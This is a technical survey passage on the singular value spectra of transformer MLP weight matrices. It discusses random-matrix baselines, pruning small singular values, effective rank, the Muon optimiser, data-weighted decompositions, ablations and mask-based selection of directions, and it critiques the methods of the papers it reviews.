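The Marchenko–Pastur law applies to large random matrices whose entries are independent and have equal variance, but the entries don't have to be Gaussian. Conjecture's *basic facts about language models during training* describes how the attention weights of Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints, change fairly suddenly from a Gaussian to a logistic distribution at about step 20,000 of 140,000. A logistic distribution has heavier tails but finite variance, so the law would still hold if the entries stayed independent with equal variance. A departure from the law would have to come from dependence between entries or differences in their variance.

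Folding the normalisation gain into W_in creates such differences. A safer baseline is to shuffle the entries of the raw matrix, then fold and centre it in the same way as the real matrix. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights and the effect of the gain but removes any structure that training gave to the arrangement of the weights.

A spectrum can also match the random one even though the matrix contains something learned. Take a random matrix with d_ff = 4d and add one step s u v^T to it. By a known result about random matrices, the step produces a singular value outside the random range only if its strength s exceeds √2 in units of σ√d:

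| Strength of the added step | Resulting outlier | Cosine between v and the top input direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | none | close to 0 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

The unit σ√d is also the typical length of one neuron's row. If a hundred neurons each gained a component of 0.14 in these units along the same direction, the combined strength would be 0.14 × √100 = 1.4, just under the threshold. Neither the spectrum nor the leading singular vectors would reveal this shared sensitivity.

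### Where trained MLPs depart from it

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared this law with the weights of the text encoder BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. For a matrix of given shape, the law's only free parameter is the variance of the entries. Staats et al. set it to each matrix's own variance because regularisation had strongly shrunk some of Llama's matrices.

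The MLP matrices often had outliers at both ends of the spectrum. In layer 10 of Pythia, W_in and W_out both had singular values above and below the range expected for a random matrix. In the same layer of Llama, the gate and up matrices did too, but the down matrix had no small outliers. The singular values of the attention matrices that write to the residual stream were almost all within the random range.

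Small outliers can appear only in matrices that aren't square. A random square matrix already has singular values close to zero, so a small value doesn't stand out. A random d by 4d matrix has no singular values below σ√d, so chance doesn't explain a lower value in a trained layer of that shape.

However, the way they fit the variance makes small outliers somewhat too easy to find. Suppose that large outliers hold 20% of a matrix's sum of squares and the rest of the spectrum is random. The fitted σ is then 12% too high for the rest, which raises the lower edge by 12%. About 3% of the ordinary singular values, roughly 30 in a stream of width 1,024, would fall below that edge even though training had not affected them. A count of small outliers would be more convincing if σ were estimated from the middle of the spectrum.

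A second comparison doesn't depend on the fit. Staats and colleagues ran text through each model, computed the covariance matrix of each layer's inputs and took its eigenvectors, which are the axes along which the inputs vary independently. For every right singular vector, they recorded its highest dot product with any of these eigenvectors. In BERT's layer 10, the highest dot products for W_in were above 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and much lower in the middle. For a random vector in 768 dimensions, the highest of the 768 dot products would be about 0.12. Pythia's W_in and W_out showed the same pattern in layer 10, as did Llama's gate and up matrices.

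The pattern varies with depth. The small end of W_out's spectrum showed no raised overlap in layer 15 of Pythia, but the small end of the down matrix's spectrum did in layer 5 of Llama. Staats and colleagues suspect that gating makes some of the down matrix's weights redundant, but the difference between layers shows that gating can't be the whole explanation.

For W_out, the comparison tests the neuron patterns but not the output directions. A high overlap means that W_out combines neurons along the axes on which their activations vary.

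For W_in, a raised overlap at the small end of the spectrum has two possible explanations. The layer may have learned to respond weakly to a direction along which its inputs vary a lot, for example because other layers use that direction for something irrelevant to this one. Or the inputs may hardly vary along that direction, so the gradient rarely changes the weights along it and weight decay slowly shrinks them. The overlap measure takes the best match among all the eigenvectors, whatever their eigenvalues, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. Reporting each match's eigenvalue would help.

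In Pythia's checkpoints, there are no overlaps at initialisation. After 1,000 updates, the largest singular vectors of every type of matrix already line up with the activation covariance. This is expected from gradient descent, because each update to a weight matrix is a sum of products between an error signal and an input, which adds the common input directions to the rows. The smallest singular vectors of W_out line up only late in training, when the overlap for the smallest singular vectors of W_in also grows sharply.

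### Removing one tenth of the spectrum

Staats and colleagues tested in Pythia whether the small outliers are just directions that the inputs don't use. If they were, removing them would not hurt the model. The researchers sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups, about 102 each at width 1,024, and set one group to zero in every matrix of one type, such as all 24 copies of W_in. Then they measured the rise in perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of books.

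In a random d by 4d matrix, the top tenth of the singular values holds 19% of the sum of squares and the bottom tenth holds 3%. Removing the largest group of singular values from W_in and W_out did the most damage, but removing the smallest group did more damage than removing groups from the middle. If damage depended only on how much of the matrix is lost, it would fall steadily from the top group to the bottom one. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports more generally that zeroing the singular values that deviate from the random-matrix prediction raises perplexity far more than zeroing those that match it.

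This favours the first explanation, that some small singular values belong to directions that matter. Alternatively, the inputs may have a large but nearly constant component along such a direction. Setting its singular value to zero then shifts each neuron's input by a fixed amount, like a change to the biases. If adding that amount back to the biases removed the damage, the direction would carry an offset rather than information about the text.

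Damage from removing singular values in the middle of the spectrum can also be hard to interpret, because a network can depend on weights it never learned. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, freezing the first two layers of one at their random starting values. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one reached 46%. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80% of the sum of singular values was gone. The fully trained network still scored about 50%, while the partly frozen one fell to chance accuracy. Its later layers had learned to use the random layers' outputs, so a layer whose spectrum looks random can still be essential to the network.

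### When cutting small singular values helps

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues introduced LASER, a method that keeps only the leading terms of a chosen weight matrix's SVD. Truncating some matrices this way, particularly MLP matrices, made the model answer questions more accurately without further training. Many matrices could lose well over 90% of their terms before performance suffered.

Staats and colleagues argue that fine-tuning explains the disagreement. Work that found small singular values essential had removed them after fine-tuning the model, whereas Sharma and colleagues had not fine-tuned theirs. To test this explanation, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning kept the final accuracy within the variation between five random seeds, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced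 accuracy sharply. According to the NeurIPS version of the paper, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning.

However, fine-tuning can repair the damage from removing directions if the removal comes first. The result from removing them before fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that they were unimportant in the pretrained model. A control would remove the smallest tenth of singular values from the pretrained BERT and let the model recover on general text before fine-tuning. Pythia also counts against the explanation that fine-tuning makes these directions important, since it had no fine-tuning and still depended on the smallest tenth in its MLPs.

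The experiments differ enough to be compatible without it:

| | Sharma and colleagues | Staats and colleagues on Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Where they cut | selected matrices | every matrix of one type |
| What they removed | all but the leading terms | one tenth at a time |
| How they chose | by searching for the best result | the same for every layer |
| What they measured | accuracy on particular tasks | perplexity on books |

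A search over many matrices can find the few where a cut helps on one task, even if the average cut hurts. In *Efficient LLM Adaptation Using a Single Gradient Step on 100 Samples*, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) replace this search with the gradient of the loss L with respect to each singular value s_i, and find that only a small subset of the matrices needs inspecting. The gradient is u_i^T (∂L/∂W) v_i. If it is positive, slightly lowering s_i reduces the loss. A small singular value can have a gradient of either sign, which is another reason not to expect the small ones to be all useful or all noise.

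Noise may still account for some of the gains. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) trained networks on data with some wrong labels and found that filtering noise out of the weight matrices significantly improved performance on new data (*Boundary Between Noise and Information Applied to Filtering Neural Network Weight Matrices*).

Staats and colleagues also warn that pruning small singular values could erase a model's alignment, its training to behave as its developers intend. Their reason is that alignment is a form of fine-tuning, but they tested only BERT on yes/no questions.

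### Effective rank by depth

Published layer-by-layer figures for the effective rank of MLPs in current open models are hard to find, and the best evidence on how it changes with depth comes from older architectures. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, measured eleven GPT-2-style models trained on different languages and kinds of text. The effective rank of both W_in and W_out fell in the last few layers, with a larger drop in W_out. The total squared weight of W_out rose with depth, while that of W_in changed less. Late layers therefore write more strongly than early ones, and along fewer dominant directions.

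The curves matched better after Garbers and Oh standardised them within each model, so the models share the shape of the curve more than its level. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) relies on the differences between models. It computes the effective rank of the gate matrix in every layer and uses the sequence to identify a model.

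Compression results give a rough indication of effective rank in newer models. *ARA* (2025) trains a compressor to set how many singular values each matrix keeps. In LLaMA2-7B, the compressor cut the attention layers' query and key matrices heavily but often left the gate and down matrices whole. In Qwen3-8B, the up and down matrices were among the most important. The number of values kept did not fall significantly in the last two layers of Qwen3-8B, so the fall in late layers of GPT-2-style models may not carry over. But the compressor's choices depend on how much a cut hurts the model as well as on the spectrum, so they can't replace measurements of effective rank.

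Garbers and Oh also tested whether the spectrum matters on its own. They gave new models random weights with a depth profile and singular values meant to imitate those of trained models. After 90,000 steps, validation perplexity was 22.24, slightly worse than the 21.68 for ordinary random weights. Copying all the weights except the token embeddings from a Chinese GPT-2 into a model for English matched ordinary random weights at 21.68 and did better than them on Wikipedia text (49.4 against 51.9).

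This suggests that the useful part of trained weights lies in the directions rather than the singular values, but each recipe was run only once. The recipe for the singular values also seems to have the layer order reversed. As printed, it makes the spectrum steepest in the first layer and leaves the last layer's unchanged, whereas the trained models' spectra were most concentrated in the last layers.

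### Weight decay and training length

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same small factor at each step, so on its own it leaves the effective rank unchanged. It steepens the spectrum only when combined with gradient updates, which keep restoring some directions while the others shrink.

How far the random starting weights fade depends on the length of training. Garbers and Oh used a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 90,000 steps. If the learning rate stayed constant and each step multiplied the weights by 1 − 0.0003 × 0.1, the starting weights would shrink to e^(−2.7), or about 7% of their original size. If the middle of a trained spectrum looks random, much of it may therefore be noise from later updates rather than what remains of the starting weights.

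Mokhtari and colleagues restate a theorem that links weight decay to stable rank. For a network with K layers, a squared penalty of strength λ and a final loss L, the average of 1/√(stable rank) over the layers is at least

√( λ / L^(1/2 − 1/K) )

If every layer had the same stable rank, that rank could be at most L^(1/2 − 1/K) / λ. With a loss of L = 3 and K = 24 layers, the limit is 165 for λ = 0.01 but 16,500 for λ = 0.0001, which rules out nothing in a stream of width 1,024. The theorem also assumes that training has reached a stationary point of the penalised loss, where every layer's weights have the same total size. In the models Garbers and Oh measured, W_out grows almost linearly with depth, so either those models were not at a stationary point or the theorem doesn't fit their architecture.

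A penalty on the singular values has a much larger effect. Andriianov and colleagues trained a LLaMA-style model with 257 million parameters using their spectral version of weight decay. At one setting, the average effective rank fell by a factor of 2.17, while the validation loss rose by 1.10%. The model performed nearly as well with less than half the effective rank, which makes it hard to interpret effective rank as the number of features the task requires.

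### The optimiser

Most recent language models were trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the step size for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It takes the running average of the gradients, computes its singular value decomposition U S V^T and updates the weights by a multiple of U V^T, so all singular values of the update are equal. In practice, a fast approximation replaces the SVD. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) introduces Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model trained with Muon, and estimates that Muon needs about 52% of the computation that AdamW needs for similar performance.

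Consider a gradient with two orthogonal parts, one from a fact that makes up 99% of the relevant training text and one from a fact that makes up 1%. Its singular values are 0.99 and 0.01, and its effective rank is 1.06. Muon's update gives both parts equal strength and has an effective rank of 2. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, propose this as the reason for Muon's advantage, and found that it learned rare facts better than Adam. In a model with 160 million parameters, they also switched individual matrices from Adam to Muon:

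| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| none | 3.924 |
| W_in | 3.717 |
| W_out | 3.702 |
| all attention and MLP matrices | 3.565 |

Switching the optimiser for either MLP matrix alone gave more than half of the total improvement. The spectra also became flatter, including those of the MLP's input and gate matrices. This doesn't show that flatter spectra cause the improvement, since changing the optimiser alters everything the model learns.

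*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) compares attention matrices trained with Muon and AdamW in a model with 124 million parameters, after up to 5,000 steps. The entropy of the singular values was on average 0.38 higher with Muon, which corresponds to an effective rank about 46% higher. The gap was much larger for one attention input matrix, where the effective ranks were 58 and 386, the higher one presumably Muon's.

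*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) also found higher entropy and stable rank in the query, key and value matrices with Muon. It computes the entropy from squared singular values and divides it by the largest possible entropy, which makes large differences in effective rank look small. In a stream of width 1,024, a random MLP matrix scores 0.98 on this scale, and a matrix with half the maximum effective rank still scores 0.90.

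*NuMuon* (2026) seems to contradict these results by describing Muon-trained weights as strongly low-rank throughout training, but such weights can have a low stable rank and still have a flatter spectrum than Adam's. The finding, from a model with the Qwen3-0.6B architecture trained on 16.8 billion tokens, is about the level of stable rank under Muon, not the difference from Adam. The paper also measures stable rank as a share of the maximum. Even random weights score only 0.25 to 0.44 on this measure, and one outlying singular value can dominate it.

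The size of Muon's effect in MLPs will remain uncertain until someone measures both entropy and stable rank in the same MLPs. If a 46% difference between optimisers holds for MLPs, it would be larger than many of the differences between layers that one might want to interpret. Comparisons of effective rank are therefore safest between models trained with the same optimiser.

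## Testing whether the model uses the directions

A singular value measures how strongly a matrix responds to an input component along the corresponding direction. On real text, that component may be tiny or constant, and even a strong response may not affect the model's predictions. To test whether the model uses a direction, we therefore need to run it on text and measure how large the component is and how much it varies, then change the component and measure the effect on the predictions.

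### Weighting the decomposition by real text

Let z be the normalised stream vector that W_in receives, with the gain folded into W_in. Over a large sample of text, z has mean μ and covariance matrix C, called the activation covariance. For a unit vector v, the variance of the reading v · z is v^T C v.

C has a symmetric square root C^(1/2), which gives C when multiplied by itself. If g is a random vector with mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, then μ + C^(1/2) g has the same mean and covariance as z. The neurons' inputs therefore vary around their mean like W C^(1/2) g, and the SVD of this product ranks steps by how much they vary on real text:

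W C^(1/2) = t_1 p_1 q_1^T + t_2 p_2 q_2^T + …

Each p_i is a neuron pattern, and t_i² is the variance of the neurons' inputs along it. The ordinary SVD gives the same ranking if the MLP's inputs vary equally in every direction.

Suppose a layer has singular value 10 on the input direction (1, 0) and 1 on (0, 1). On real text, the first component of the stream is always 3, while the second varies with a standard deviation of 2. Then C is diagonal with entries 0 and 4, and the weighted singular values are 10 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 2 = 2. The direction with the larger singular value in the weights contributes nothing to the differences between tokens, and the effective rank falls from 1.36 to 1. If the first component instead varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weighted singular values would be 1 and 2 and the effective rank would rise to 1.89, so weighting by data can raise or lower the effective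 rank.

The constant component still adds 30 to the neurons' inputs along the first pattern at every token, as a bias would. Using the average of z z^T in place of C includes this offset and gives singular values of 30 and 2. It's usually clearer to report the mean separately and use C for the directions.

One can compute the weighted decomposition without a matrix square root:

```
Z = normalised stream vectors on real text, n by d
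Z = Z - mean of its rows
C = transpose(Z) @ Z / n
L = cholesky(C + tiny * identity)   # C = L @ transpose(L)
P, t, _ = svd(W @ L)
reading_vectors = transpose(W) @ P
```

The reading vector r_i = W^T p_i determines how strongly pattern p_i responds to z, since p_i · Wz = r_i · z. On real text the readings r_i · z are uncorrelated, but the vectors r_i need not be orthogonal. For example, suppose W is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and the two stream components have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The ordinary input directions are the two axes, which are 90 degrees apart. The reading vectors are (1.84, 0.40) and (−0.79, 0.92), which are about 119 degrees apart.

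Keeping the first k patterns replaces W with (p_1 p_1^T + … + p_k p_k^T) W. By the Eckart–Young theorem applied to W C^(1/2), no other matrix of rank k gives a smaller average squared error in how the neurons' inputs vary on this text. ASVD, one of the compression methods Xu tested, is a rougher version of this method that accounts for the typical size of each input coordinate but not the correlations between them.

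Weighting by data also removes the need to decide whether the normalisation gain belongs to W or to the inputs. The neurons receive the same numbers either way, so the weighted singular values are the same. Weighting helps more for W_out. If A is the covariance of the neurons' activations, then W_out A W_out^T is the covariance of what the layer writes, and the left singular vectors of W_out A^(1/2) are the principal components of those writes. Scaling a ReLU neuron's input weights up and its output weights down by the same factor changes the raw spectrum of W_out, but it doesn't change the writes or their principal components.

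With this weighting, the directions may reflect the text more than the layer. The squared singular values of a random d_ff by d matrix with d_ff = 4d differ by a factor of at most about 9. If the variances in C differ by a factor of 1,000, even a random W gives a weighted ranking that mostly follows C. The sensible control is to repeat the calculation with a shuffled W and the same C. Staats and colleagues avoid this problem when they measure overlaps between singular vectors and the eigenvectors of C, because they compute the singular vectors from the weights alone.

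The text sample also has to be large. Even if the inputs vary equally in every direction, a sample of 4d independent tokens gives estimated variances from 0.25 to 2.25 times the true value, by the Marchenko–Pastur law. With 100d tokens, the range is 0.81 to 1.21. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so matching these ranges with real text takes more tokens.

A few unusual tokens can also dominate C. In one attention head of GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found a singular direction whose values were 20 to 25 times larger on the first token of a prompt than on later ones. If a reading had size 22 on the first token and 1 elsewhere, the first token would account for a third of the sum of squares in a text of 1,000 tokens, and for 97% in a prompt of 15. Dropping the first token, or computing C with and without it, is an easy precaution.

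### The effective rank of activations

The activation function can turn one input direction into many dimensions of activation, so the neurons' activations can occupy more dimensions than the rank of W_in. Suppose three ReLU neurons read the same number x but have biases 0, −1 and −2. Their pre-activations vary along a single direction, (1, 1, 1), but their activations for x = 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), which are linearly independent. Finding how many dimensions a model's activations occupy requires measuring them on text.

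Szatkowski and colleagues used such a measurement when they found that the ratio of effective rank to vector length was lower in larger models. They computed the ratios on WinoGrande, a benchmark of pronoun puzzles, in a study of Gemma3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5.

Effective rank can rise even when its ratio to the number of neurons falls. If one model has twice as many neurons as another and the ratio drops from 50% to 40%, the effective rank is still 60% higher. The ratio also depends on the amount of text, because n tokens can't produce a rank above n. With 5,000 tokens, the ratio can't exceed 25% in a layer of 20,000 neurons, but it could in principle reach 100% in a layer of 5,000. Unless the sample has many more tokens than the widest layer has neurons, wider models could therefore have lower ratios even if they used their neurons in the same way.

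Szatkowski and colleagues interpret the lower ratio as redundancy that lets the model skip part of the computation. To test how much it can skip, they set all but the largest entries of each vector to zero and recorded the largest share of zeros that preserved 99% of the model's accuracy. This share tended to rise with model size and was generally highest for the activations that enter the down matrix. Zeroing entries of the MLP's input worked about as well as zeroing entries of the gate, except in the largest models.

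The two trends agree, but low rank and sparsity are different properties. Suppose one of four neurons fires on each token, and each fires equally often. Then 75% of the activations are zero, but the activations spread equally over all four dimensions, so the layer can skip three neurons at each token but can't drop any direction. If all four neurons instead always fire in the same proportions, none of the activations is zero, but they occupy only one dimension, so one neuron could replace all four.

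### Removing a direction from the weights

Measuring how much a direction varies doesn't show that anything later depends on it. The simplest causal test is ablation, which removes the direction and compares the model's predictions before and after. In the weights, this means subtracting one term of the SVD:

W − s_i u_i v_i^T = W (I − v_i v_i^T)

The right-hand side shows that subtracting the term is the same as deleting the component along v_i from the input to this one matrix. Other layers and attention heads still receive that component. Projecting v_i out of the residual stream is a much larger intervention, because it removes the component for everything downstream.

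Subtracting a term from W_out removes whatever the layer writes along one output direction and leaves the rest of its output at that token unchanged. Subtracting a term from W_in has a more complicated effect because the activation function comes afterwards. Suppose three ReLU neurons have inputs 2, 0.5 and −3, and the subtraction lowers each by 1. Their activations go from (2, 0.5, 0) to (1, 0, 0), so they fall by 1, 0.5 and 0. At another token, they would fall in different proportions. Ablating one input direction therefore doesn't remove a single output direction.

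Millidge and Black ablated directions they had labelled with token lists. Removing a direction specifically affected the tokens that matched its label, and they found this effect quite robust. But changing the model's actual output was surprisingly hard. They attributed this to redundancy, since many layers seemed to do similar processing at once. Their worked example was an attention head, whose value and output matrices form one linear map from the residual stream back to itself. The result applies to MLPs only by analogy, which is closer for W_out than for W_in.

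Checking whether the top prediction changes is a poor test of whether the model uses a direction, because several layers may contribute to the same prediction. Suppose the word "fire" leads the next best token by 4 points in the final scores, and eight layers each contribute 0.5 points of that lead. Removing one contribution leaves a lead of 3.5, so the model still predicts "fire", but the odds of "fire" against the next best token fall by a factor of 1.65. Measuring the change in token scores would detect this effect, which counting changed predictions would miss. Removing the related directions from all eight layers together would show whether they jointly matter.

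The replacement value also affects the result. Setting a reading to zero removes its average as well as its variation. If v_i · z is always close to 3, ablation shifts the neurons' inputs by an amount that never occurs in normal use, and the damage may have little to do with the information the direction carries. Replacing the reading with its average, v_i · μ, avoids this, and can be done by subtracting the term from W and adding s_i (v_i · μ) u_i to the bias. Taking the reading from a different prompt also keeps it within its usual range.

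An ablation also needs a control that removes a similar amount of variance from the neurons' inputs. A random direction usually accounts for less of this variance than a leading singular direction, so removing it would do less damage even if the singular direction had no special role. Fairer controls are directions that account for the same variance, or random rotations of a group of neighbouring singular vectors.

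### Which directions a task needs

Testing directions one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. Ahmad and colleagues, who published their study at NeurIPS in 2025, let an optimiser choose a set of directions instead. They gave every singular direction in the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small a mask value m between 0 and 1. A direction with m = 1 works as usual. A direction with m = 0 takes its reading from a corrupted prompt, one that differs slightly from the original but has a different correct answer. In between, the matrix receives

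m x + (1 − m) x_corrupt

along that direction. The matrices that compute attention scores are an exception, since there m simply shrinks the singular value. The optimiser leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the masks to minimise

KL( original predictions ‖ masked predictions ) + λ × (sum of all mask values)

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows the more they differ. The second term adds λ for each direction kept. With the published λ of 0.00015, dropping a direction lowers the total if it raises the divergence by less than 0.00015. A smaller λ would keep more directions, so the share kept depends on λ as well as on the model.

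Ahmad and colleagues used three tasks. In indirect object identification, a sentence mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model has to supply the other name. In the greater-than task, the model completes the end year of an event, given its start year. In the gender pronoun task, it chooses "he" or "she" to match a name.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full model | Exact match |
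|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

A divergence of 0.21 means that the masked model gives the original model's likely tokens a probability lower by a geometric average factor of about 1.23. For pronouns, the masked model performs nearly as well as the full one. For greater-than, the exact match is 0.33, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that pruning had minimal impact. Exact match is apparently the share of prompts on which the two models have the same top token. Many end years are correct in this task, so the top token may easily change without the answer becoming wrong, but checking this would require accuracy figures.

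The shares in the table combine attention and MLP directions. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each with 64 directions in its query-key matrix and 65 in its value-output matrix once biases are included. Its 12 MLPs have 769 input and 768 output directions each. That makes 37,020 directions, just under half of them in MLPs. Keeping 8.7% means keeping about 3,200, which could be 17% of the attention directions and none of the MLP directions, or the reverse. The paper's higher figures, up to 99.5% pruned, also count roughly 700 directions per attention matrix whose singular values are zero.

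The method for filling in dropped directions also limits what the shares mean. Suppose one direction encodes that the next word should be a name. Its reading is the same in the original and corrupted prompts, so setting m = 0 changes nothing and the optimiser drops it. Yet the model may fail the task if that direction is deleted. A small set of kept directions is therefore enough to distinguish a prompt from its corrupted version, but may not be enough to perform the task on its own.

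One of the attention directions shows both why singular values mislead and why a low mask value needs care. It belongs to head 7 of layer 11, has a singular value of 22.07 and promotes tokens such as "herself" and "her". Judged by its weights and label, it should be central to the pronoun task, but its mask value is 0.00001. Its average reading is 0.755 when the answer is "he" and 0.774 when it is "she":

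| Direction | Singular value | Reading for "he" | Reading for "she" | Difference in what it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, head 7, first | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.4 |
| Layer 10, head 9, first | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.5 |

The last column multiplies the difference in readings between the two cases by the singular value. The layer 11 direction has more than twice the singular value of the layer 10 direction, but its product is only about a twentieth as large. It resembles the input direction that never varies in the two-direction example. It also writes a nearly constant vector of length about 17 at these positions. The corrupted prompt supplies the same vector when m = 0, so the low mask value is not evidence that deleting the direction would be harmless.

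Ahmad and colleagues then tested some of the pronoun directions by intervention. For several attention directions at once, they replaced the reading with its average for the other gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. They also tried multiplying the change by a constant:

| Strength of the change | "He" predictions that became "she" | "She" predictions that became "he" |
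|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

At natural strength, the swap usually turns "he" into "she" but rarely turns "she" into "he". The directions clearly affect the choice, but other parts of the model must contribute much of the evidence for "she". The perfect flip rates that the paper emphasises are weaker evidence that the model uses these directions, because they depend on amplification. Pushing the final residual stream far enough along any vector that the unembedding associates with "she" will produce "she", whether or not the model normally writes that vector.

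Even without amplification, interventions of this kind can mislead if the direction mixes one that correlates with the feature and another that affects the output. Suppose the stream's component along axis a tracks gender but no later layer uses it, while its component along axis b is always zero but would strongly affect later layers if it were not. The component along the diagonal (a + b)/√2 then tracks gender because of a, and changing it changes the model's answer because the change also adds something along b. The diagonal would pass both the correlation test and the intervention test, although neither a nor b normally affects the answer. Intervening separately on a and b would expose the problem. Singular vectors can mix directions in this way when their singular values are close.

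Ahmad and colleagues report that the learned sets gave substantially lower divergence than sets of the same kind chosen by largest singular value or at random. This supports the idea that a direction's usefulness is not the same as its singular value. However, an optimiser that tries thousands of combinations has an advantage over a fixed rule, whatever directions it chooses from. Running the optimiser on randomly rotated directions or single neurons would test whether singular vectors are particularly good building blocks. They list the link between singular directions and separate subroutines as an assumption without formal justification. Their masks can also only scale existing singular vectors, not find better ones nearby.

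### Direct contributions to the prediction

Masks must be retrained for every task. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, by Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak, proposes a measure that needs no training and focuses on MLPs. According to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), it was a Spotlight paper at the conference, ranking in the top 2.2% of submissions.

Xue and Andrzejak call each term of an MLP matrix's SVD a Detector-Effector Unit. How strongly the input matches one singular vector, the detector, sets the strength of the other, the effector. In W_in, the detector is an input direction and the effector is a neuron pattern. In W_out, the detector is a neuron pattern and the effector is an output direction. Each unit describes only one matrix multiplication, so it doesn't match W_in's input directions to W_out's output directions.

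Their second tool, Subspace Contribution Analysis, quantifies the direct causal contribution of individual units to the model's predictions. For W_out, the algebra of such a direct contribution is simple. Let a be the vector of neuron activations at one token, q_i the neuron pattern of step i and w_k the unembedding row of vocabulary token k, with the final gain folded in. If ρ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream, step i adds

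s_i (q_i · a) (w_k · u_i) / ρ

to the score of token k by the direct path, which skips all later layers. The formula combines the singular value with the two quantities it leaves out, namely how strongly the neurons activate the step and how much the unembedding responds to the result. A step with a large singular value contributes nothing if either of the other factors is zero.

These contributions add up exactly to the layer's direct effect on the token's score, apart from the output bias, but so would the contributions from any other set of orthogonal output directions. Suppose the layer writes (3, 0) and the token's unembedding row is (1, 0). Along the two axes, the contributions are 3 and 0, so one direction seems to account for the whole effect. Along two directions at 45 degrees to the axes, they are 1.5 and 1.5. The dominance of a few directions is therefore meaningful only if they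 account for more of the effect than the same number of directions from a rotated set would.

Xue and Andrzejak claim that their method is fast and faithful to the weights, but any orthogonal decomposition of the matrix would have both properties, so neither helps to decide whether singular vectors are the right units. In an early layer, the direct path may also carry very little of an output direction's effect.

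### Whole matrices against tiles

*Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, an August 2026 preprint from the company Aquin Labs, tests an alternative to decomposing the whole matrix. It splits each weight matrix of Gemma-2-2B into tiles, which are blocks of neighbouring columns, and decomposes each tile separately. The down matrix has 2,304 rows and 9,216 columns, so it splits into 18 tiles of 512 columns, and keeping the top two output directions of each tile gives 36. The preprint compares these with the top 36 output directions of the whole matrix, with the columns of largest norm and with random directions.

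The main measure is the share of the layer's output that lies along a direction. If h is the vector a layer writes at one token and u is a unit vector, this share is (h · u)² divided by the squared length of h. The "energy lift" of u is its average share over 16,384 tokens from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, minus the average share for a random direction. An average share of 1 would mean that the layer always writes along u. In 2,304 dimensions, the average share for a random direction is about 0.0004.

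The preprint measures the whole layer's write because measuring only one tile's write would automatically favor small tiles. A tile with a single column can write only multiples of that column, so its one direction captures everything the tile writes. Single columns scored 0.999 on their own write but close to zero on the whole layer's.

| Layer | Directions from tiles | Directions from the whole matrix | Largest columns |
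|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.000 |

Directions from tiles score 7 to 11 times as high as those from the whole matrix, except in the last layer. The preprint concludes that a single SVD of the whole matrix poorly summarises what the layer writes.

The measure can't support that conclusion because it can count the same direction more than once. The output directions of the whole matrix are orthogonal, so their shares of any one write add up to at most 1. The scores appear to be averages over each set, and 36 orthogonal directions can't average more than 1/36, or 0.028. Directions from different tiles have no such limit, since several tiles can return almost the same vector. If one direction captures 17% of the write, 36 copies of it would average 0.17 but together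 still capture only 17%.

Adding back the random share and multiplying by 36 gives the sum of the shares for each set of directions. In these five layers, the top 36 directions of the whole matrix together capture between 45% and 59% of the average write, compared with 1.6% for 36 random orthogonal directions. For the tiles in layer 18, the shares add up to about 6.2, which is possible only if many of the directions overlap heavily. The attention results are consistent with this. Each attention set has only eight directions, so the ceiling is 0.125, and the whole matrix scores between 0.055 and 0.102.

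A fair comparison would measure the subspace each set spans. It would make the directions in each set orthogonal, add up their shares, and compare the total with that of the best subspace of the same dimension, which comes from the principal components of the layer's writes. Subtracting the average write first would also matter. The preprint's measure doesn't subtract it, so a direction can score highly just because the layer writes the same vector at every token.

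A second experiment suggests that a small number of directions captures much of the write. For each token, it reconstructs the write from the eight most active directions in a set and compares the result with that of a random set of the same size. In layer 6, a set with one direction per tile (18 in all) captured 0.54 more of the write than the random set, and a set with 16 per tile (288 in all) captured 0.53 more. The preprint takes this early plateau to mean that extra directions are mostly redundant. But the experiment uses at most eight directions per token regardless of the set's size, which also limits what extra directions can add.

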